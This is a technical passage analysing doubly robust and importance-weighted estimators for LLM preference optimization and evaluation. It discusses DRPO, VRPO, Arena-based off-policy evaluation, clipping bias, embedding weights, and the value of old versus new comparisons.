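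The DRPO experiments tested two versions of the method, one with a Bradley–Terry reward model and the other with a general preference model. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in pairs, with the order within each pair randomized. On summaries, both versions clearly beat DPO and PPO. On dialogue, the version with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version was about level with DPO and won 57% of its comparisons with PPO, which used the same reward model.

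In *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, the slides for a talk on the method, Xu, Ye and colleagues add seven variants of DPO to the comparison. The AlpacaEval 2 columns below show how often each model trained on the dialogue data beat the fine-tuned model that training started from. They used this baseline instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo responses because every method scored poorly against those.

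| Method | Main change to DPO | DRPO's win rate against it on summaries | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | – | 83.90% | 84.09% |
| Dr. DPO | Reweights pairs to resist noisy labels | 72.5% | 92.16% | 90.93% |
| rDPO | Corrects the loss for flipped labels | 65.0% | 86.89% | 85.71% |
| cDPO | Treats labels as slightly uncertain | 63.5% | 85.05% | 84.28% |
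| CPO | Drops the reference model | 90.0% | 73.59% | 71.28% |
| ORPO | Drops the reference model | 57.5% | 75.92% | 53.91% |
| IPO | Uses a squared loss | 98.5% | 78.29% | 78.88% |
| RSO | Selects pairs by rejection sampling | 69.5% | 80.62% | 79.50% |
| DRPO | | – | 86.38% | 84.84% |

DRPO beat all seven variants on summaries but came third on AlpacaEval, behind Dr. DPO and rDPO. Its uncorrected lead over DPO on AlpacaEval was six of the 805 instructions. The win rates on summaries are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 comparisons per method. In that case, DRPO's 57.5% win rate against ORPO would have a standard error of 3.5 points.

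DRPO's 98.5% win rate against IPO is hard to attribute to double robustness, because the two methods maximize the same objective when data are unlimited and the reference is correct. The wrong reference could explain some of the gap, since IPO depends on it, but a margin this wide may also mean that IPO trained badly. Xu and colleagues ran DPO and most of its variants with default settings, while for PPO they tried several KL coefficients and, on dialogue, several learning rates.

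Like PPO but unlike DPO, DRPO samples new responses from the current policy at every step, which also gives it an advantage over DPO that is unrelated to the correction.

PPO is therefore a fairer comparison, but it uses the reward differently from DRPO. PPO maximizes the reward itself, so a lead of 8 over another response counts twice as much as a lead of 4. DRPO's Bradley–Terry version converts these leads into win probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.982, so it gains little from pushing the reward higher. This could explain why it beat PPO on dialogue, where Xu and colleagues found that PPO sometimes collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model was overconfident. They used the reward model from the first of three epochs to reduce the problem.

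Since clipping also shrinks the correction, the direct method alone might perform about as well. Training DRPO without the residual term would test this, and so would varying the cap.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of doubt. It was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear, which favors methods that learn to be brief. In one published example, it praised a DRPO summary for clarity even though the summary got wrong who had sent private photographs to whom. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses a related problem in training data by correcting for biased AI labels in DPO and IPO.

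All of these DRPO results come from the method's own developers, who used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and say that hardware limits kept them from testing much larger ones.

### Variance reduction for reward fitting

Four of the same researchers had earlier applied the doubly robust idea to fitting the reward, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), assumes that developers know $\mu$ or can approximate it closely. It fits the reward with the help of an auxiliary preference model $\hat g$, which is usually larger or more flexible than the reward model.

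Let $\ell(x,y,y',z)$ be the reward model's loss on a pair with label $z$, and let $\bar\ell(x,y,y')$ be its average when $\hat g$ supplies the label probabilities. VRPO minimizes the average over the dataset of

$$\ell\big(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)},Z\big)-\bar\ell\big(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big)+\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid X)}\big[\bar\ell(X,y,y')\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. If $\mu$ is correct, the other two cancel on average, so the expected loss doesn't change even if $\hat g$ is wrong. If $\hat g$ is correct, the first two cancel on average, and the third gives the loss on new pairs with accurate labels. With the usual logistic loss, the first two terms simplify to

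$$-\big(Z-\hat g(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\big)\big(r_\phi(X,Y^{(1)})-r_\phi(X,Y^{(2)})\big),$$

which is the residual again, this time multiplied by the difference between the two rewards.

VRPO uses no importance weights because it targets the reward model that best fits pairs from $\mu$, as ordinary training does. It therefore does not correct for the shift from $\mu$ to $\pi$. Ye and colleagues prove that when the reward model is misspecified, VRPO estimates this best fit with less variance than ordinary training. The best fit of a misspecified model depends on how often each pair appears, and VRPO replaces the random frequencies in the recorded data with an average over all pairs that $\mu$ could produce.

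In the running example, with correct $\mu$ and $\hat g$, the doubly robust objective would remove about a fifth of the variance of the loss gradient at the best Bradley–Terry fit. The remaining variance comes from label noise. The gain vanishes for large samples if the reward model is correctly specified. It also vanishes if $\mu$ always gives the same response.

The method could handle the shift to $\pi$ if we multiplied the first two terms by the pair weight and drew the new pairs in the third term from $\pi$. This would give a doubly robust version of OCRM, the reward-model correction of Ackermann and colleagues. The extreme pair weights would then multiply only the residuals.

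VRPO can also train a policy directly by using DPO's implicit reward for $r_\phi$, and Ye and colleagues test mainly this version. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on film reviews with simulated Bradley–Terry labels. Out of a maximum expected reward of 1, VRPO reached about 0.95 for most sampling temperatures when $\mu$ and $\hat g$ were both correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and less than 0.8 when neither was. In another run, VRPO still beat DPO when they built $\hat g$ from DPO's own fitted reward. The theory predicts no such gain when the preference model is correctly specified, and they suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly.

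On the dialogue data with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO to DPO in 78–81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO beat the supervised model in 92–95% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 81–89%. Gradients exploded with the logistic loss on this dataset, so Ye and colleagues switched VRPO to a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. The change of loss doesn't explain the gain, because DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 40–46% of their comparisons.

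The improvement on summaries was modest. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a poor estimate of $\mu$, since the model they used was trained only on summaries that people preferred.

VRPO's third term adds new pairs labeled by a general preference model. DPO had neither the pairs nor the labels, so they could help explain VRPO's lead over DPO. Online sampling can't explain it, because VRPO doesn't sample from the policy during training. To measure what the correction contributes, Ye and colleagues would need to run DPO on the same new pairs, labeled by the same model.

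## Whether double robustness survives the move from items to texts

The doubly robust guarantee requires either correct propensities or a correct preference model. It also requires overlap, fitted models that are independent of the data, and labels that depend only on the prompt and the two responses. Recommender systems often come close enough to these conditions for the guarantee to be useful. With language models, developers usually have to give up at least one of these conditions to get a usable estimate.

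### Overlap and the bias from clipping

The film and coat ratings had moderate weights, but overlap can fail for recommenders too. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, consider systems that choose among thousands or millions of items. When they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 with the same amount of data, the mean squared error of inverse-propensity weighting grew more than 300-fold, and doubly robust estimates also became much less accurate. The large number of possible actions therefore causes the difficulty, and text has far more of them than any catalog. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows $10^{300}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

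If $\pi$ generates a response that $\mu$ never generates, the data contain no residual to correct the preference model's error on that response, so the error stays in the estimate even if the developer knows $\mu$ exactly. More often, $\mu$ gives the response a tiny but nonzero probability, so the weight is very large and the developer clips it.

Clipping brings back part of the same error. Let $c(w)$ be the clipped weight, and suppose $\mu$ is correct. As before, $q(x,y)$ is the true chance that $y$ beats a draw from $\mu$, and $\hat q(x,y)$ is the preference model's prediction. With unlimited data, the direct part of the estimate averages $\mathbb E_\mu[w\hat q]$ and the correction averages $\mathbb E_\mu[c(w)(q-\hat q)]$, while the true total preference is $\mathbb E_\mu[wq]$. Subtracting gives

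$$\mathbb E[\hat p_{\mathrm{clip}}]-p^*=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[(c(w)-w)(q-\hat q)\big]=\mathbb E_{x,\,y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(c(w)-w)(g^*-\hat g)\big].$$

When clipping changes any weights, it biases the estimate unless the preference model is right wherever they change or its errors happen to cancel. Clipping therefore removes the protection that correct propensities would otherwise give against a wrong preference model.

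In the running example, suppose $\hat g$ is always 0.5 and the cap is 1.5. Only C's weight changes, from 2.5 to 1.5. The bias is $0.2\times(1.5-2.5)\times(0.59-0.50)=-0.018$, so the estimate converges to 0.509 instead of 0.527, and two thirds of the direct method's error remains. A wrong denominator would have the same effect. If the analyst believed that $\mu$ writes C with probability 0.33 instead of 0.20, C's weight would also be 1.5.

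The loss is larger for texts. Suppose the weights are log-normal, the KL divergence is 5 nats, and the preference model overrates every response with a weight above 10 by 0.05. These responses make up 80% of $\pi$'s output, so they add 0.040 to the direct method's estimate. With a cap of 10, the correction reduces this error only to 0.035. With a cap of 2.5, the upper limit in DRPO, the correction would remove even less.

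In theory, the cap can grow with the dataset so that the bias eventually disappears. But a cap of $\sqrt n$ would reach 10,000 only with 100 million pairs, and even then clipping would lose about 6% of $\pi$'s probability. The same bias may also have caused the leveling-off in the film review experiment.

### A test on Arena prompts

The most extensive test of these estimators on language models comes from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and compared five policies:

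- the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which supplied the logged data
- a clone, with the same model and prompt but a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers

GPT-5 scored every response, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its scores as the truth. Depending on the run, the estimators had these scores for 5% to 100% of the responses and relied for the rest on GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that cost about one sixteenth as much. A fitted curve converted the judge's scores into predictions of GPT-5's, and some versions also used response length. The outcome was a score for one response rather than a comparison of two, but an estimate of total preference also weights one response at a time, so the weights raise the same problem.

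The direct method generated new responses from each policy and averaged their converted scores. The weighted estimators used only the base policy's responses, and the doubly robust estimators used both sets of responses. The table averages 1,250 runs per estimator, covering five sample sizes, five shares of GPT-5 labels and 50 random seeds. The error column leaves out the unhelpful policy.

| Estimator | Policy pairs ranked correctly | Root mean squared error |
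|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores without conversion | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Direct | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Direct, using length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalized weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stabilized weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | 90.9% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, using length | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly, so the weighted estimates were useless for choosing a policy. Landesberg and Narayan expected the doubly robust estimate to do best, but it only matched the direct method. With raw weights, the correction made the ranking much worse.

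The weights failed even though stabilizing them gave a high effective sample size. The next table shows why a high effective sample size is misleading here. Coverage is the share of logged responses that fall in a region typical of the target policy, defined as the 90% of the target's own responses with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilized | Coverage | Inflation of standard error |
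|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by low coverage, along with unreliable response probabilities. They prove that weighting inflates the standard error by at least

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt b}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

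where $b$ is the coverage and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within the typical region. But the first factor is only 1.3 for the modified prompt, 1.8 for the unhelpful policy and 2.1 for the larger model. If the published inflation figures follow this formula, most of the inflation comes from the second factor, which is the familiar problem of very unequal weights. The modified prompt had the best coverage of these three policies and the largest inflation.

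Stabilization hid this problem without solving it because, as with clipping, the weights became stable by no longer describing the target policy. The procedure replaces each weight with a rising or falling function of the judge's score and blends these functions with a constant weight of 1 to minimize variance. By default it also caps the variance of the weights at 1, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50%. At an effective sample size of 95.4%, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the weighted average stays close to the base policy's own average score. This would explain why the rankings were close to chance while the error was small. The four policies in the error column probably had similar true scores, so an estimate near the base policy's average was never far off.

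Landesberg and Narayan also simulated responses of 25 to 400 tokens with exact weights, so the propensities contained no estimation error. For medium and large differences between policies, coverage fell from over 80% to under 1% as the responses grew longer, and the error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. With the smallest difference, the weighted estimate stayed closer to the direct one.

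### Propensities that even a known model cannot supply

A recommender's developers can set or estimate the few propensities they need, but nobody can compute the probability of a complete response drawn from a mixture of models that was not logged.

The clone shows how hard this can be even when the model is known. It is identical to the base policy, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%, but the measured effective sample size was 26.2%. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, a typical weight would be wrong by a factor of about three. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the errors come from mismatched tokens, rounding and variation between calls to the service that computed the probabilities. They found only one hosting service that could compute these probabilities reliably, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for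 their chat models.

A developer can avoid some of this noise by running both models on the same hardware. The clone test can't reveal an error that affects both scores equally, such as the wrong sampling temperature, so a good result would not prove the propensities are correct.

Noise unrelated to response quality mainly reduces precision. Normalizing the weights removes most of the resulting bias, but at the clone's effective sample size, an estimate needs nearly four times as many responses for the same precision. Systematic errors are worse, for example if the estimated probabilities are too low for long answers and the preference model also overrates those answers.

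### Preference models and policies fitted to the same data

Xu and colleagues call the independence condition mild, because developers can meet it by splitting the data. This takes little compute for recommenders, although the joint training method for ratings doesn't do it. It also took little compute for Landesberg and Narayan, whose fitted model was a simple curve that they could refit 2,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. For a preference model with billions of parameters, splitting the data into five parts means five training runs. The developer should also keep all the pairs for a prompt in the same part, because they may share responses.

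An external preference model avoids the extra training, but one trained on other policies' responses may rank policies wrongly, as in the running example. Only usable importance weights can correct that error.

The target policy has to be independent of the labels too. Suppose every label is a coin flip, so no policy is better than any other. A policy trained on these labels makes each recorded winner 20% more likely and each loser 20% less likely. With $\hat g=0.5$ and the correct $\mu$, every pair contributes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times0.4\times\tfrac12=0.6$, so the estimated total preference is 0.6 when the true value is 0.5. For a 100-token response, a 20% increase requires each token to become only about 0.2% more likely. Effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because all the weights are close to 1, but evaluating the policy on new prompts and labels, or on a set held out from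 all training, would reveal it.

Xu and colleagues' theorem on training allows the policy to depend on the data, and its $\sqrt{v/n}$ term covers the resulting error. But the complexity $v$ of a class of neural networks can be comparable to the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and the 64,832 Reddit summarization comparisons, the term would be about 124, which does not restrict a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem may still describe how the error changes with more data, but it does not show that the error is small for a language model of ordinary size.

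### Labels that depend on more than the text

In a recommender, the context includes the user, so the method can account for each person's taste, but a preference dataset often records only the prompt and the responses. Labelers can disagree without violating the assumption, as long as the mix of labelers doesn't depend on which responses they see. But if one team judged the early model's responses and another team, with new instructions, judged the later model's, $g^*$ would depend on which model wrote the text as well as on its content. Importance weighting would then count the difference between the teams as a difference between the responses.

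Xu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and their experiments don't test that assumption. A direct test would have current labelers relabel a random sample of the old pairs. Because labels are noisy, the test should compare average preferences, not single labels.

Automatic judges satisfy the condition more easily, because they receive only the text and their instructions. But the estimate then describes the judge's preferences, and how those preferences relate to better labels can change with the policy. Landesberg and Narayan check for such changes by labeling some responses from each new policy. The conversion curve fitted on the base policy worked for the clone, the modified prompt and the larger model. For the unhelpful policy, it overestimated GPT-5's scores by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate programming test, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the converted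 scores were 0.065 too high.

They recommend 50 to 200 such labels per policy, which is enough to detect an error as large as 0.31. But comparison labels are noisier than numerical scores. With 200 yes-or-no labels, the standard error is about 0.035, so the check would reliably detect only errors of about 0.10 or more, and many useful improvements in total preference are smaller than that.

### Weights for similar texts

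In Landesberg and Narayan's simulation, the outcome depended only on the first token and random noise, so the ratios for later tokens only added variance. Weighting each response by the ratio for its first token alone would have given an unbiased estimate whose variance did not grow with length.

Saito and Joachims turn this idea into a general method. Each action $y$ has an embedding $e$, a description such as a film's genre or a vector of numbers. They replace the ordinary weight with the ratio between how often the two policies produce that embedding:

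$$w(x,e)=\frac{\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)}{\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)}.$$

The method only needs the two policies' embeddings to overlap. In one example, the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes 20% of the time, and another action has a weight of 4. Both actions can produce the same three embeddings, whose weights are 1.5, 0.56 and 1.2, so no embedding is missing from the data.

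The estimate is unbiased if the embedding captures everything about an action that affects the reward. Its variance is never higher than that of ordinary weighting, and is much lower when actions with the same embedding have very different weights. If the embedding leaves something out, the bias depends on how much rewards differ among actions with the same embedding, and on how differently the two policies divide probability among those actions.

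In the running example, suppose the embedding separates A from B and C but can't distinguish B from C. The weights become 0.4 for A and 1.6 for both B and C. The largest weight falls from 2.5 to 1.6, but the estimate is 0.500 instead of 0.527. The new model's advantage comes from writing C more often, and the embedding hides this change by grouping C with B.

A more detailed embedding reduces the bias but brings back the large weights. Saito and Joachims therefore suggest leaving out the less relevant dimensions, accepting some bias for a lower total error. Choosing which dimensions to leave out is harder for text than for films. Changing one digit in a mathematical answer, or adding the word "not" to medical advice, may barely move the embedding but reverse people's preference.

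*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao et al., 2025) applies a related idea to generated sentences. The policy chooses a prompt, and a language model with fixed parameters writes a sentence from it. Only the displayed sentence gets feedback, such as a click. Treating each prompt as a separate action would waste information, because different prompts can produce similar sentences.

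Their method uses a kernel $K(y,y')$, a function that is large when two sentences are similar. It spreads each policy's probability over neighboring sentences and then takes the ratio:

$$w_K(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{y'}K(y,y')\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}K(y,y')\,\mu(y'\mid x)}.$$

It is enough for the data to contain sentences similar to those the new policy would produce, a condition Kiyohara and colleagues call similar sentence support. A bandwidth setting controls how similar they have to be. Widening it shrinks the weights but treats more sentences as interchangeable. The developer can estimate the denominator of the weights once, by sampling sentences from the old policy and averaging their similarity to each logged sentence. During training, the new policy generates sentences, and those close to a logged one share its reward.

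Kiyohara and colleagues tested the method on personalized film descriptions and report a fivefold performance increase in the experiment that used a full language model. The gain was largest when there were many prompts to choose from. Their setting is easier than preference optimization because the same fixed model writes every sentence. When training changes the language model itself, its responses can become unlike any of the logged ones. A kernel would then have to be very wide to cover any logged responses, and quite different texts would count as equivalent.

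A developer could compute embedding weights for preference data by using a classifier to estimate the ratios from embeddings of the responses instead of their full text. With a doubly robust estimate, the embedding would need to explain only the preference model's errors, not people's preferences as a whole. None of these experiments tests that combination on pairs of long responses.

### Staying close to the old model

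Another way to keep the guarantee is to restrict the target policy so that the weights remain moderate, as in best-of-$N$ sampling. Such a policy can still be much better than $\mu$. If people always agreed on which of two responses was better, a policy that produced only the better half of $\mu$'s responses would have weights of 0 and 2, and it would beat $\mu$ 75% of the time. Producing only the best quarter would raise this to 87.5%, with a largest weight of 4. Disagreement between people lowers these figures.

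The KL penalty used in training usually enforces a much weaker limit. The policy that maximizes total preference with a KL penalty is proportional to $\mu(y\mid x)\exp(q(x,y)/\beta)$. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. This limit is 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$, but about $7\times10^{10}$ for DRPO's $\beta=0.04$. If the penalty uses a reference model other than $\mu$, it doesn't bound the weights relative to $\mu$.

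The policy that writes only the better half of $\mu$'s responses is 0.69 nats from $\mu$, whereas the weighted DPO runs on Reddit summaries effectively stopped at about 30 nats. Training changes wording and style throughout a response, including in ways that matter little to whether people prefer it, and all of these changes affect the importance weight.

### Old comparisons or new ones

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) examines preference training in terms of coverage, another name for overlap. New comparisons avoid the overlap problem because their responses come from the target policy. A developer needs to know how many old comparisons provide as much information as one new one.

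For total preference, there is a simple answer when $\mu$ is correct and $\hat g$ is always 0.5. The doubly robust estimate then has a variance per old pair of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w)}8-\Big(p^*-\frac12\Big)^2.$$

A new comparison between a response from $\pi$ and one from $\mu$ gives a label of 0 or 1, with variance

$$p^*(1-p^*)=\frac14-\Big(p^*-\frac12\Big)^2.$$

The last terms are the same, so an old pair is more informative than a new one if the variance of the weights is below 2 (an effective sample size above one third of the actual sample size). In the running example, the variance is 0.63, and an old pair is about as informative as three new ones. The estimate already uses the fact that two identical policies each win half the time, so the old labels are needed only to estimate the effect of the difference between the policies.

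The next table extends the calculation to log-normal weights, for a total preference near one half.

| KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\mu$ | Average per token in a 100-token response | Standard error from 10,000 old pairs | New comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.005 | 0.005 | 11,600 |
| 1 nat | 0.01 | 0.009 | 3,100 |
| 2 nats | 0.02 | 0.026 | 370 |
| 3 nats | 0.03 | 0.071 | 50 |
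| 5 nats | 0.05 | 0.52 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the correction is worth using. With 10,000 old pairs and a policy that has moved 1 nat, correcting the direct method reduces total error whenever the preference model's bias is much more than 0.01. Short responses help because they keep the divergence small. At 0.01 nats per token, a 20-token answer is only 0.2 nats from $\mu$, and the standard error is about 0.0025. Once the divergence reaches 5 nats, however, 10,000 old comparisons contain about as much information as one new label.

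Clipping adds less bias when the preference model is accurate. If the model's win rates are off by at most 0.01 and the cap removes 20% of $\pi$'s probability, the clipped estimate has a bias of at most 0.002. The clipped correction then adds little variance and may still remove part of the remaining error. In Landesberg and Narayan's results, the doubly robust estimate with stabilized weights ranked policies almost as well as the direct method, but its confidence intervals were worse. They scored 0.136, compared with 0.054 for the direct method, on a measure that penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value.

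Developers can also combine old and new data. If $\pi$ supplies 10% of the responses in a pool of 10,000 pairs, the weights cannot exceed 10, so the standard error is at most about 0.011, however far $\pi$ has moved from $\mu$. This compares $\pi$ with the pool instead of with $\mu$, but since $\pi$ beats itself half the time, a simple rescaling recovers the comparison with $\mu$.

Double robustness works best when developers apply it to missing labels instead of missing responses. Suppose they generate new responses from $\pi$, pair each with a response from $\mu$, predict every comparison with $\hat g$, and ask people to judge a random 5% of the pairs. The average prediction plus the average residual on the judged pairs is an unbiased estimate, provided that those labels weren't used to fit $\hat g$. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the corresponding estimator for numerical scores is efficient.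 The propensity is now the probability that a pair gets a label, which the developers set to 0.05. Every residual therefore has a weight of 20, however long the responses are, and no one needs the probability of a text.
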